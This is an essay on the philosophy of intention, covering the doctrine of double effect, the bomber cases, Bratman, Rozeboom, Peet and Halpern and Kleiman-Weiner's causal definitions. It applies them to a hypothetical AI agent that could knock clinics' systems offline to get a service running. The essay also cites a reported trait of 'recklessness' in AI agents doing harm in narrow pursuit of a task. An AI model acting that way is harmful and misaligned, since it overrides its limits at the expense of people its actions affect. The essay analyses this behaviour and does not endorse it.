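# Plan search, outcome ranking and the line between means and side effects

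## Two ways of choosing a plan, and two ways a plan can do harm

An agent pursuing a goal can do harm as a means or as a side effect. Suppose a driver late for a train sounds the horn to frighten a pedestrian off the crossing. The fright is a means to catching the train, because it clears the road. If the driver also speeds through a puddle and soaks someone on the pavement, the soaking is a side effect, because it doesn't help the driver catch the train. Moral philosophers have treated this difference as important, mostly because they think harm used as a means is harder to justify than equal harm done as a side effect.

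It is less clear where the difference comes from. It might come from how an agent searches for a plan. People rarely survey every possible future. They look for a way to get what they want, and they attend to the steps in that plan differently from its side effects. An agent that compared whole futures, with the harms in each already counted, might have no use for the difference. Or the difference might have little to do with search, and depend on what the agent values and how its actions bring that about. The answer affects what to expect from more capable agents, which can search more widely. If the difference exists only because search is narrow, it would weaken as search widened.

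The question is a practical one for AI agents that act on their own. In its 2026 account of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic identified a trait it called recklessness, a readiness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. An agent could fit that description by using harm as a means to complete the task, or by ignoring harm that the task causes as a side effect.

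### Means, side effects and the two bombers

A *means* is an effect that a plan needs in order to reach its goal. A *side effect* is an effect of the plan that does not help to reach the goal. An agent *foresees* an effect if it predicts the effect before acting, and it can foresee side effects as well as means. A means can come at any stage before the goal. *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney, 2006) describes the standard test, by which a component of a plan is a means if it helps to cause the end or some earlier stage of the plan.

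The doctrine of double effect gives moral weight to this line. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone under attack may use force that kills the attacker if he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers turned this into four conditions: the act must be good or neutral; the agent must aim at the good effect and not the bad one; the bad effect must not produce the good one; and the good must be weighty enough to justify the harm. Many versions add that the agent must look for a less harmful way to achieve the good effect.

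So a harm does not become acceptable just by being a side effect. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain. Milder, secular versions have no absolute ban on harm as a means, but they require a stronger justification for it than for the same harm as a side effect.

Philosophers usually explain the doctrine of double effect with two wartime pilots. The strategic bomber, whom some writers call the tactical bomber, destroys a munitions factory and knows that the raid will kill civilians nearby. The terror bomber kills civilians in order to break the enemy's morale. Both raids kill the same number of people with the same certainty and do equal damage to the enemy's war effort. Defenders of the doctrine hold that the strategic bomber may be justified and the terror bomber is not. A side effect can be something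 the agent has weighed with care. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints a version of the case by Michael Bratman, a philosopher who ties intention to planning. In it, the strategic bomber has worried a lot about the children in a school beside the factory and has concluded that the military gain outweighs their deaths.

Jonathan Bennett compared the terror bomber and the strategic bomber in a 1980 lecture printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He rejected the common description of the terror bomber's killing as "direct", because the strategic bomber also drops live bombs on people's heads, and any number of events can come between a pilot's movements and the deaths in either raid. The raids differ in what the deaths lead to. In the terror raid, the deaths lead to the pilot's goal, while in the factory raid, the bombing that serves the goal also causes deaths, but those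 deaths lead to nothing the pilot needs.

To identify the pilots' intentions, Bennett proposed asking each of them whether he would have been less likely to fly the raid if he had believed it would kill no civilians. The answer depends on what else changes along with that belief. If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still expects morale to fall, the strategic bomber still expects the factory to burn, and both answer no. If each man also revises his beliefs about everything he thinks is causally connected with the deaths, both answer yes. The terror bomber no longer expects morale to fall, and the strategic bomber, who is sure that he cannot hit the factory without killing civilians, concludes that a raid with no deaths must have missed. Bennett's solution was to revise only the beliefs about what the deaths would have caused. The terror bomber then no longer expects morale to fall and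 answers yes, while the strategic bomber still expects to destroy the factory and answers no.

The words "without it the plan fails" in the definition of a means need the same one-way reading. To test whether the plan fails, we remove only the effect and what depended on it, and keep whatever led up to it.

Bennett drew the line but could not see why it should matter morally. Each pilot would rather have the civilians die than call off the raid. Each would be glad to hear that many had died, the terror bomber because morale will now fall and the strategic bomber because it shows that his bombs hit the factory. Each would also spare the civilians if he could get his result some other way. One reply is that a terror bomber who sees a survivor climb out of the rubble has reason to drop another bomb, while the strategic bomber has none. Bennett answered that this affects the survivor's chances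 only if the first raid might fail, whereas the doctrine is supposed to hold when the deaths are certain. That answer is fair for such cases, but real plans do go wrong, and the two pilots would then act differently. Two questions remain: whether an agent's plan contains a line between means and side effects, and whether the agent, or anyone else, has reason to care about it.

### Ranking outcomes and searching for a plan

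A *utility function* gives each complete outcome a number, higher for better. When an agent is unsure which outcome an act will lead to, it can multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results to get the act's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

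An *outcome ranker* is an agent that scores every complete outcome open to it and takes the plan whose outcome scores best. This is the ideal agent of much economic theory. The economist Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that such an agent has to attach a value to every possible outcome, put all of them in one consistent order, and know what each option will lead to, or at least the probability of each result. He found no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity.

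Simon suggested that people use a cruder method. They sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, consider only some of the options, often one after another, and take the first satisfactory one. For example, a man selling a house sets a price he will accept and sells to the first buyer who offers it. Simon tried a similar procedure on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, but he could choose a move after examining fewer than 100. This way of choosing is usually called satisficing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines as going through the available options until one meets a threshold set in advance.

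From here on, a *bounded planner* is one that searches a limited set of plans for one that reaches the goal, and scores nothing else except, perhaps, the length of the plan. It is simpler than Simon's chooser, which could have several thresholds at once, such as a minimum salary and a tolerable climate when choosing a job. A chooser of that kind could search very few plans and still require that nobody gets hurt. The bounded planner has no such threshold, so it differs from an outcome ranker in both how much it searches and what it scores. It is easy to attribute the effects of one difference to the other.

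### One task, four plans

Suppose that an agent must get a service running by noon, and that four plans are open to it.

In plan S the agent switches power to its own machine. The service starts, and the switch cuts off clinic A's computer system for a day. In plan M the agent crashes clinic B's system, which stays down for a day. The crash triggers an emergency failover, an automatic procedure that brings backup equipment into use. The failover releases a spare server, and the service starts on it automatically. In plan W the agent requests a new machine and sets it up, which takes longer and harms nobody. In plan N the agent does nothing, and the service does not run.

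Clinic A's outage in plan S is a side effect, like the harm in the factory raid. If clinic A somehow stayed up while the power still reached the agent's machine, the service would run just as well. Clinic B's crash in plan M is a means, like the harm in the terror raid, because without the crash there would be no failover, no spare server and no service.

The failover needs only the first moments of the crash, so one could object that most of clinic B's lost day is not a means to the agent's goal. Bennett pressed a similar point about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead for long enough to end the war. He took this to show that nobody had a firm theory of what people intend as a means. Delaney replied that the bomber still needs some way to make the civilians seem dead, and the way he uses is killing them. Even if we split up the outage, S and M still differ, because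 part of clinic B's outage helps the agent's plan succeed in M, while no part of clinic A's does in S.

The agent scores 10 points if the service runs. It loses 0.1 points for each step and a further number of points, the *harm weight*, for each unit of harm. One clinic going without its system for a day counts as one unit. If the harm weight is zero, the agent ignores harm.

| Plan | Steps | Harm | Score at harm weight 0 | Score at harm weight 1 |
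|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (outage at clinic A is a side effect) | 3 | 1 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| M (crash at clinic B is a means) | 3 | 1 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| W (new machine) | 9 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| N (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At harm weight 0, S and M tie for first place, and an outcome ranker could pick either at random. At harm weight 1, each loses a point and the ranker picks W. The choice switches at 0.6, where the penalty for the harm equals the penalty for W's six extra steps.

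S and M both score 9.7 minus the harm weight, whatever that weight is. The score depends on whether the service runs, how many steps the plan takes and how much harm it does, and the two plans are the same on all three. Even with a large harm weight, the ranker scores a plan that uses a clinic as a means the same as one that harms a clinic only as a side effect.

A bounded planner that looks at plans of up to 4 steps cannot find W, which has 9, and it rules out N because N does not get the service running. It takes whichever of S and M it finds first. A preference for short plans would not help it choose, since both have 3 steps. If the search order changed, a different clinic would lose its system, but the planner's goal does not distinguish between these outcomes.

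The narrow search and the missing concern for harm are each enough to cause the harm. With the full score and a harm weight of 1, the 4-step planner still chooses between S and M, because they score 8.7 and its only other option, N, scores 0. An agent with harm weight 0 that considers all four plans also picks S or M, this time because it prefers them to W. An agent chooses W only if it searches far enough to find it and puts enough weight on harm to prefer it.

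The doctrine of double effect gives a different verdict. M fails because the harm to clinic B produces the good result. S also fails while W is available, because the agent could avoid the harm to clinic A. The doctrine distinguishes M from S only when W is unavailable. S might then pass, if the service matters enough to justify a clinic's lost day, while M would still fail, or would at least need a stronger reason. Without W, an outcome ranker with a harm weight of 1 again chooses between M and S at random.

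### Where the line might lie

One possible answer is that the line between means and side effects comes from how an agent searches for a plan. To work out plan M, an agent has to arrange for clinic B to crash, but it can work out plan S without arranging anything about clinic A. Means would then be the effects a planner must think about to have a plan at all, and side effects would be those it can leave out. If this is right, an agent that ranks finished outcomes has no such line, and humans may sense one because their minds cannot consider everything. That sense should fade as the search widens.

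Another candidate is the causal structure of the plan together with the agent's aims. Plan M needs the crash no matter who found the plan or how. An outcome ranker that picks M by coin toss depends on clinic B's crash just as much as a bounded planner that found M first. The aims matter because the same events can switch roles when the goal changes. For a saboteur who wanted clinic A offline, the outage in plan S would be the goal and the running service a side effect. On this view, no amount of search can remove the line between means and side effects, but the line may have no effect on what the agent chooses, as is the case for the ranker.

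The last candidate is a separate rule about means, which an agent follows in addition to searching and scoring. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) proposes such a rule for machines, using a logic in which one effect counts as a means to another if removing the things involved in the first would prevent the second. An agent with a rule against harmful means would reject M and might go on to consider S, even though it scores them equally. The definitions of the ranker and the planner don't include such a rule, so somebody would have to build it in or train it in. Whether it would survive in a more capable agent is a separate question from how widely that agent searches.

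The last two candidates could both be right: causal structure and aims could determine which harms are means, while a rule determines whether the agent treats those harms differently. The search answer is harder to reconcile with them, because it implies that an outcome ranker that picks M is not using clinic B's crash as a means, even though its plan fails without the crash.

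## Philosophical argument: can one choose a whole outcome and intend only part of it?

Bratman's strategic bomber thinks hard about the children his raid will kill. He compares a future in which the factory burns and the children die with one in which neither happens, and he chooses the raid. If he has chosen that whole future, it is hard to see how he can intend the fire without also intending the deaths. The same problem arises for any agent that compares complete outcomes. If choosing an outcome meant intending everything in it, such an agent would intend every harm it foresaw in the outcome it chose, and we could not use its intentions to tell means from side effects.

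Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, set out the difficulty as three claims that each look plausible but cannot all be true:

- A fully rational person can foresee an important side effect of an action without intending it.
- A rational person who weighs an important side effect and goes ahead anyway decides on the side effect too.
- Whoever decides on something intends it.

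Philosophers use the bomber as the standard example of someone who foresees deaths without intending them. This conflicts with the argument that he weighed the deaths and went ahead, so he decided on them and therefore intends them.

None of the claims is easy to give up. If a rational person had to intend every important side effect she foresaw, only an irrational person could meet the conditions of the doctrine of double effect, and critics could dismiss it at once. The link between deciding and intending seems just as hard to deny. Peet (2023) points out in *Contrastive Intentions* that many philosophers treat deciding to do something as forming an intention to do it, and that it is hard to make sense of a request to decide to do something without intending to.

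### Harman and Goetz: smaller decisions

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), denied that a decision includes its side effects. As Rozeboom explains his view, the simplest decision covers a goal and a straightforward way of reaching it, and other decisions should stay as close to that pattern as possible. A person who notices an important side effect should believe that it will happen but not add it to her decision. Adding it would take extra thought for no benefit, since she already keeps track of it in her beliefs. On this view, the strategic bomber decides to destroy the factory and merely believes that the children will die.

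In a 1995 article, Stewart Goetz also kept side effects like these out of the decision, but for a different reason. He held that a decision includes only the features of an act that the person counts in its favour, because only those can explain her decision. The children's deaths count against the factory raid, so they are not part of the decision to fly it.

Harman and Goetz agree about the bomber but can disagree about welcome side effects. Suppose an employee asks for a day off to watch her son march in a parade, and is pleased that the request will distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work. Harman would leave the distraction out of her decision, while Goetz's principle could include it. Goetz distinguishes reasons for an act from reasons against it. For unwelcome harms, this usually gives the same result as the distinction between means and side effects, because such a harm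 is a reason for an act only when it helps bring about something the person wants.

Rozeboom objects to both views that believing a decision will have a bad effect does not settle whether to accept that effect. He imagines a father who cannot both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. The father decides to go to the interview but can't face deciding to leave the child at school, so he treats that as something he merely predicts. He has not settled the question he was deliberating about. Rozeboom also argues that someone who learns of a serious bad effect after making a decision may reasonably reopen it. Learning of the effect means coming to believe it will happen, so if that belief were enough to settle whether to accept the effect, the discovery could not leave her in doubt.

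This shows that belief is not enough, but the further requirement may not be a decision. Rozeboom himself describes it as a kind of willingness, close to consent. Someone who discovers a drawback late has not yet weighed it. Once she has weighed it and kept to her plan, Harman could say that she tolerates it without having decided on it.

If Harman is right, the line between means and side effects depends on the fact that thinking takes effort. An agent could notice every side effect and still leave them out of its decision to save effort, but if thinking were effortless, it would no longer have Harman's reason for leaving the deaths out. It would still have Goetz's reason, because even an agent with unlimited time could distinguish the features that count for a plan from those that count against it.

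### Bratman: the whole scenario and the three marks of intention

Bratman, by contrast, accepted in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people choose whole scenarios but denied that they intend everything they choose. A person may begin with a simple chain of steps towards a goal and then notice further effects. Once she takes those effects seriously, she is choosing the larger scenario that includes them. Peet quotes Bratman's remark that this requires only "a certain clear-headedness and intellectual honesty".

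Bratman also warned against what he called Divide and Ignore, a way of deliberating in which a person notices the harms of an act but sets them aside without adding them up. Suppose an act brings a benefit worth 10 points and three harms worth 4 points each. Each harm is smaller than the benefit, but the act as a whole is worth −2.

Bratman explained how someone could choose the whole and intend only a part by appealing to what intentions are for. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he had argued that people settle on plans in advance to coordinate what they do over time. Someone can want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational, because her intentions have to fit together into a plan she believes she could carry out.

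The 1987 book gives intention three marks, each of which separates the two bombers.

Someone who intends to do something has to work out how to do it. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he may need to know when the school is full and which bombs would bring down its roof. The strategic bomber has to work out how to destroy the factory, but he doesn't also have to work out how to make sure that the children die.

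An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose a commander proposes dropping leaflets the day before the raid, which would empty the school and leave the factory working. The terror bomber would have to give up his plan to agree to this, because there would be no children in the school to kill, while the strategic bomber can agree and has good reason to.

Finally, an intention guides effort. If the children move to a shelter across town, the terror bomber has to follow them, while the strategic bomber keeps flying towards the factory. Likewise, if there is a survivor, only the terror bomber has reason to drop an extra bomb.

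The strategic bomber can give the deaths their full weight when he deliberates and still have no need to work out how to cause them, no reason to refuse the leaflets and no reason to chase the children. On Bratman's view, the difference between means and side effects lies in what the agent goes on to do after choosing, so it remains even when he has weighed the whole outcome.

Bratman thought that a person can be to blame for something she does not intend. In the 1984 paper he describes a runner who intends to run a marathon and knows it will wear down his sneakers. The runner works out how to reach the track by nine, but he does not look for ways to wear down the sneakers. If they are a family heirloom and he notices the wear as he runs, Bratman would say that he wears them down intentionally, though he still doesn't intend to. Bratman likewise allowed that the strategic bomber kills the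 children intentionally.

Another of his examples shows that an agent can rely on something without intending it. A skilled basketball player knows that he must stop on his left foot to shoot a jump shot. The stop is a means, since the shot fails without it. But Bratman held that the player may intend only the shot, because his skill takes care of the details. An agent could likewise carry out a practised routine without intending a harm that is part of it. Bratman's distinction is therefore close to the one between means and side effects, but the two do not always match.

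### Rozeboom's objections and conditional intentions

Bratman's marks help identify what a person intends, but they do not explain why someone who has chosen a whole scenario would intend only part of it. As Rozeboom reads him, Bratman answered by appealing to personal policies. The strategic bomber may have a policy against killing children. Intending their deaths would conflict with that policy, so it keeps him from intending them.

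Rozeboom objects that Bratman has not shown why a decision must cover the whole scenario. A person can avoid Divide and Ignore by forming one belief about all the costs together, as Harman would recommend. What she decides on then need not overlap with what she intends. She might decide on a pleasant side effect while intending the goal and the steps towards it.

He also objects that the appeal to policies covers too few people. If a pilot has no policy against killing children, nothing keeps their deaths out of his intention. The need to save thought wouldn't exclude them either, because the pilot already has the whole scenario in mind and picking out a part would take extra effort. Yet people are supposed to be able to foresee side effects without intending them, whatever their policies. On Bratman's explanation, a callous pilot would intend the deaths and a scrupulous one would not, even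 though both fly the same raid on the factory.

Peet adds that policies allow exceptions. Someone can have a policy of wearing a seat belt and break it in special circumstances without giving it up, so the bomber could treat this raid as an exception and intend the deaths. If he is knowingly acting against his policy, he is inconsistent even if he doesn't intend the deaths.

These objections weaken Bratman's explanation more than they weaken his marks of intention. The callous pilot neither looks for ways to kill the children nor follows them to their shelter, so by those marks he too does not intend their deaths.

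Rozeboom looks for the missing explanation in what happens before a decision. The employee who might ask for a day off is again the example. To deliberate about asking, she has to consider the request as serving some end, in this case seeing the parade. She may believe that the request would also distract her supervisor, and even be glad of it, but that does not make the distraction her end. Rozeboom concludes that deliberation already involves a conditional intention, here to ask for the day off in order to see the parade, provided that the employee decides to ask.

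Rozeboom supports this with an example about a deadline. Suppose she has to ask in person by five o'clock, it is now three, and the journey takes two hours. She must set off now or stop deliberating. He takes this pressure to act as a sign that she already has an intention of some kind, since intentions are what commit people to taking the necessary steps.

When she decides to ask, she knows that the condition holds, and her conditional intention becomes an ordinary one. Her decision covers everything that made her hesitate, including the side effects, while her intention covers only the act, the end and any means she had already included. The decision and the intention therefore always overlap, but the intention usually covers less.

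Side effects could still be part of the conditional intention, but Rozeboom gives two reasons why they normally aren't. First, nothing requires including them, because a conditional intention does not conclude deliberation as a decision does. Second, including them would take extra thought, since the employee would have to watch for any further steps needed to bring them about. His account, like Harman's, therefore relies partly on economy of thought. If thinking took no effort, an agent would still have no obligation to intend the side effects of its choices, but it would have one less reason to leave them out.

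Peet is not persuaded that intending a side effect takes more thought than accepting it. Rozeboom's account also requires giving up the idea that intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning, which Peet finds hard to do.

### Peet's contrastive intentions

Peet proposes instead that an intention relates a person to an act and an alternative. In his main example, a billionaire offers Ben $3 million to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben starts pumping and then discovers a family inside. The payment depends only on his pumping the gas, and Ben doesn't want to kill anyone, but he keeps pumping and the family dies.

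It sounds wrong to say that Ben intends to kill the family, but natural to say that he intends to kill them rather than stop pumping. Peet takes the second sentence to be literally true. On this reading, Ben is committed to killing the family over stopping, but not over letting them live. When people say someone "intends" something without naming an alternative, they usually mean the person is committed to it over every alternative. Peet calls this an all-out intention, and Ben has no all-out intention to kill.

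This lets Peet keep a version of all three claims in the puzzle. Ben weighs the deaths and decides on them only relative to stopping, so he intends them only relative to stopping. He can still foresee them without an all-out intention to bring them about.

Peet applies the idea to a case that Bratman used to argue that people can do things intentionally without intending them. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but playing both improves his chance of a prize. If he hits one, he does so intentionally. Bratman argued that the player cannot have intended to hit it, because he would then also have intended to hit the other, and a rational person does not intend two things he knows are incompatible. Peet replies that the player intends to hit the first target rather than neither,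 and the second rather than neither, and that these intentions are consistent.

The strategic bomber intends to kill the children rather than leave the factory standing, but he does not intend to kill them rather than spare them. As Bennett pointed out, the terror bomber would also spare the children if he could break the enemy's morale in some other way, so willingness to spare them does not distinguish the two. The pilots differ in whether they would have to change their plans if the school emptied before the raid. The strategic bomber could still do exactly what he intended, while the terror bomber would need a new plan.

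The clinic example shows why a ranking alone cannot capture this difference. Plan S (clinic A's outage is a side effect) and plan M (clinic B's crash is a means) score the same, and at a harm weight of 1 the agent would gain one point in either case if it could run the service without the outage. But only plan M would have to change to spare its clinic. Peet compares the structure of intentions to that of preferences, but he adds that intentions involve a commitment. The commitment to a particular plan separates the two cases.

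Peet accepts that Ben's intention has Bratman's marks only in a weakened form. Ben doesn't have to find a way to kill the family, because the pumping will do it, but he does have to overcome his reluctance, perhaps by looking away or thinking about the money. Peet counts this as a problem the intention poses. Ben's belief that the family will die might seem to pose the same problem without any such intention. Peet answers by changing the case so that Ben expects the family to smell the gas and escape, but resolves to keep pumping if they don't. Ben then no longer believes that they will die, but he still believes that they might, which could be enough to explain why he has to steel himself.

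### Chisholm's stag and king

Roderick Chisholm held that a foreseen effect is part of what a person intends. Duff quotes his principle of "the diffusiveness of intention" in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. If a rational man acts with the intention of bringing about one thing, and believes that by doing so he will bring about that thing together with another, then he acts with the intention of bringing about the two together. On this view, a hunter who fires at a stag, knowing that killing it will also kill the king, intends the death of the stag and the death of the king together. Chisholm did not conclude that the hunter intends the king's death by itself.

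Roughley defends a similar view in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*. He holds that the most typical intentions are the attitudes that decisions produce, so someone who chooses a package intends the package. Bratman had argued that the strategic bomber does not intend the deaths even as part of a package, because he is not disposed to work out how to kill the children, or to go after them if he could destroy the factory without killing them. Roughley replies that this begs the question. On his view, the bomber intends the package only because he thinks its parts are inseparable, and he could drop that intention if they could be separated.

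The reply is fair, but the same complaint applies to Roughley's starting point. He identifies intentions by the decisions they come from, while Bratman identifies them by what they lead a person to do. Both accounts can describe the bomber without contradiction, and he behaves the same way under either description.

Roughley argues that the bomber still aims only at the part of the outcome that he sees as his reason for choosing the whole, and accepts the rest. The same distinction applies to hope, even when nobody is planning anything. Polly, who is following an election in a distant country, hopes that a certain party wins because its economic policy would reduce poverty. She knows that it would also bring in repressive measures, which she accepts but doesn't hope for. If Roughley is right, an agent could distinguish what it aims at from what it accepts just by comparing outcomes, as long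 as it treated some part of the best outcome as its reason for choosing the whole.

Duff would say that the hunter intends to kill the stag *despite* killing the king, because saying that he intends to kill the stag *and* the king implies that he fires partly in order to kill the king. "Despite" conveys that the hunter foresaw the king's death, had a reason to avoid it and is responsible for it.

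Duff identifies what someone strictly intends by asking whether the act would have failed, at least in part, if the effect had not occurred. He applies this test to Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. The explosion would have been just as successful from Barrett's point of view if nobody had died, so he did not strictly intend the deaths. Duff still holds that if Barrett was certain that people would die, he killed them intentionally and was fully responsible.

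Duff's question must be about the plan as the agent understood it. Roughley imagines that the strategic bomber destroys his target, but the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths. The deaths were still a side effect of his plan, which relied on the loss of the weapons to make the enemy surrender.

### An agent that ranks once and then acts

Bratman's marks all concern what an agent does with a choice after making it, so an agent that did nothing further might lack them. Suppose the harmless plan, W, is unavailable and an outcome ranker picks M by coin toss. M already specifies every step, and the agent carries out the steps in order without checking their results or considering anything else.

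Clinic B's crash then has none of the three marks of intention. The agent doesn't have to work out how to cause the crash, because the plan specified that before the agent chose it. The agent considers no other plans, so an intention would have nothing to rule out. If clinic B's system survives the attempt, the agent does nothing about it. The running service, which is the agent's goal, also lacks all three marks, so by Bratman's account the agent intends nothing, including the crash and its own goal. The crash is still a means, since M fails without it.

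We can restore the guidance of effort with a small change, by having the ranker compare plans that include instructions for what to do if a step fails. If clinic B's system stays up under M, the service isn't running, and another attempt could gain 10 points while losing 1 point for the harm and 0.1 for each extra step. If clinic A's system stays up under S, the service is already running, and another step to shut the clinic down would lose 1.1 points and gain nothing. As long as a second attempt on clinic B has a reasonable chance of working, the best version of M includes one, while the best version of S leaves clinic A alone. The ranker still scores whole outcomes, but the plan it selects treats the means differently from the side effect.

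When two plans tie, the agent needs something like the other two marks. If it compared S and M again halfway through and tossed another coin, it could keep switching between them and finish neither. It would do better to store its choice and treat it as settled. Bratman gave this as one use of intentions, since people sometimes have to settle between equally attractive options. A stored commitment to M would rule out any other task that required clinic B to stay up, while a commitment to S would leave the agent free to find clinic A a backup power supply. If the agent stored only an outline of M, it would still have to work out how to crash clinic B.

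### The limits of the argument

This kind of argument can show that choosing a whole outcome and intending only part of it is coherent, but not that any particular agent works that way. Whether people store their plans separately from their beliefs about side effects is a question for psychology. The argument also leaves open whether the distinction between intended effects and side effects matters morally. In the passage that Information Philosopher reprints, Bratman says that one can recognize the distinction without giving it the moral weight that the doctrine of double effect does, and that he is mainly interested in the psychology.

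The bomber cases may also be a poor guide to what the distinction reveals about an agent. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci notes Bratman's admission that the two pilots may differ only in the options they face. The strategic bomber might have bombed the school if that had been the only way to weaken the enemy. In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci also considers pilots who have the same motive and both believe that killing the children and destroying the factory would each weaken the enemy. He asks what could make their intentions differ, and suggests that each pilot may simply pick.

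Bratman can accept that answer, because he thinks intentions serve partly to settle choices between equally good options. But we could learn little about what an agent values from an intention formed by picking between such options. If an agent tossed a coin between S and M, the result would determine whether it was committed to crashing clinic B, but wouldn't change how much it cared about the clinic.

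## Formal definitions: drawing the line for an agent that maximizes utility

Bratman's marks of intention describe what an agent does after it has chosen, so they don't help with an outcome ranker that picks a plan and simply carries it out. Another approach is to consider what the agent would have chosen if an effect were going to happen anyway. Suppose a burglar breaks a window to get into a house, and the noise wakes a neighbour. If a storm had already broken the window, the burglar would have climbed straight in. If a barking dog had been about to wake the neighbour, the burglar would still have broken the window. To draw the line this way, we need to know the agent's options, how it scores them and what it believes about causes, but not how it found its plan.

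Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention for AI. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook on multiagent systems described the attempt to formalize intention as "the road to hell". The definitions that apply most directly to an agent that ranks outcomes use causal models.

### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value from the variables that influence it. In the clinic example, one variable records which plan the agent chooses. Others record whether clinic A's system is down, whether clinic B's system has crashed, whether the failover has released the spare server and whether the service is running. Under the model's equations, clinic B's system crashes if the agent chooses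 M, the failover releases the server if clinic B's system crashes, and the service runs if the failover releases the server or if the agent chooses S or W.

To work out what would have happened if clinic B's system had crashed anyway, we replace the equation for the crash with the value "crashed" and leave every other equation alone. The crash no longer depends on the agent's choice, but the failover still depends on the crash, so the service runs even if the agent does nothing. Bennett needed the same one-way reading for his question about the two pilots, in which the results of the deaths change but not what led up to them.

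Setting a variable by hand can also separate things that always occur together. In plan S, the agent knows that it will take the power if and only if clinic A's system goes down. In many formal logics, an agent that intends one of two things it knows to be equivalent must also intend the other. Logicians call this difficulty the problem of side effects, and *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a logic of intention should not include the rule that causes it. In a causal model, we can set clinic A's outage by hand and leave the power where it was.

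### If the effect were going to happen anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use these models to define intention for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Let *a* be what the agent does and *O* the variable, or set of variables, that we are asking about. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if there is a set of variables *O*′, which includes *O*, such that

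EU(*a*) ≤ max<sub>*a*′ ∈ REF(*a*)</sub> EU(*a*′, with *O*′ fixed as under *a*)

and no smaller set drawn from *O*′ satisfies the same inequality.

EU(*a*) is the expected utility of what the agent does. REF(*a*) is a *reference set* of alternatives, such as doing nothing. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the best alternative in that set when every variable in *O*′ keeps the value that *a* would have given it. The agent therefore intends an effect if some alternative would be at least as good if that effect were going to happen anyway.

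The definition refers to sets because an agent can have several reasons to act, and removing just one may not change the decision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and that he values each death at 50 points. Leaving aside the risk of prison, the bomb is worth 100 points to him. If either Rufus or Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. Doing nothing becomes as good as planting the bomb only when both deaths are fixed, so he intends both. The rule against larger sets than necessary prevents bystanders' deaths from counting as intended. If Louis cares only about killing Rufus, fixing Rufus's death is enough to remove his reason to act, so he doesn't intend Sibella's.

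In the clinic example, doing nothing is the only alternative in the reference set. If clinic B's system were going to crash anyway, the service would run even if the agent did nothing. At a harm weight of 0, doing nothing would then score 10 against 9.7 for M, so the agent that chooses M intends the crash. If clinic A's system were going down anyway, doing nothing would leave the service off and score 0 against 9.7 for S, so the agent that chooses S does not intend the outage.

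An agent with a harm weight of 1 would choose W, the harmless plan, so this comparison assumes that W is unavailable. If clinic B's crash were coming anyway, doing nothing would score 9 and M would score 8.7, with the difference due to the penalty for M's three steps. If clinic A's outage were coming anyway, doing nothing would score −1 and S would score 8.7. The answers stay the same because the harm occurs on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. An agent can therefore care a good deal about clinic B and still intend the crash.

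### The choice of alternatives and variables

These results depend on comparing each plan with doing nothing. If the reference set for M included S, M would be no better than one of its alternatives before we fixed anything. The empty set would then satisfy the inequality, so the agent would intend nothing by choosing M, not even to run the service. If the reference set contained only W, an agent with a harm weight of 0 would intend only to save six steps, because W also gets the service running.

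Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a man can take no job or one of two jobs that each pay $1,000. One job would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents. The money is worth 5 points to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and the effort of either job takes away 1 point. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend. If we compare this choice with taking no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if we compare it with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. They suggest comparing against a natural default, such as doing nothing, sometimes together with what society expects, and they accept that people can disagree about the right model. For the clinics, doing nothing is a sensible default because we want to know what each plan relies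 on to get the service running at all.

Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on which variables the model uses. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if she cannot imagine hitting him without killing him.

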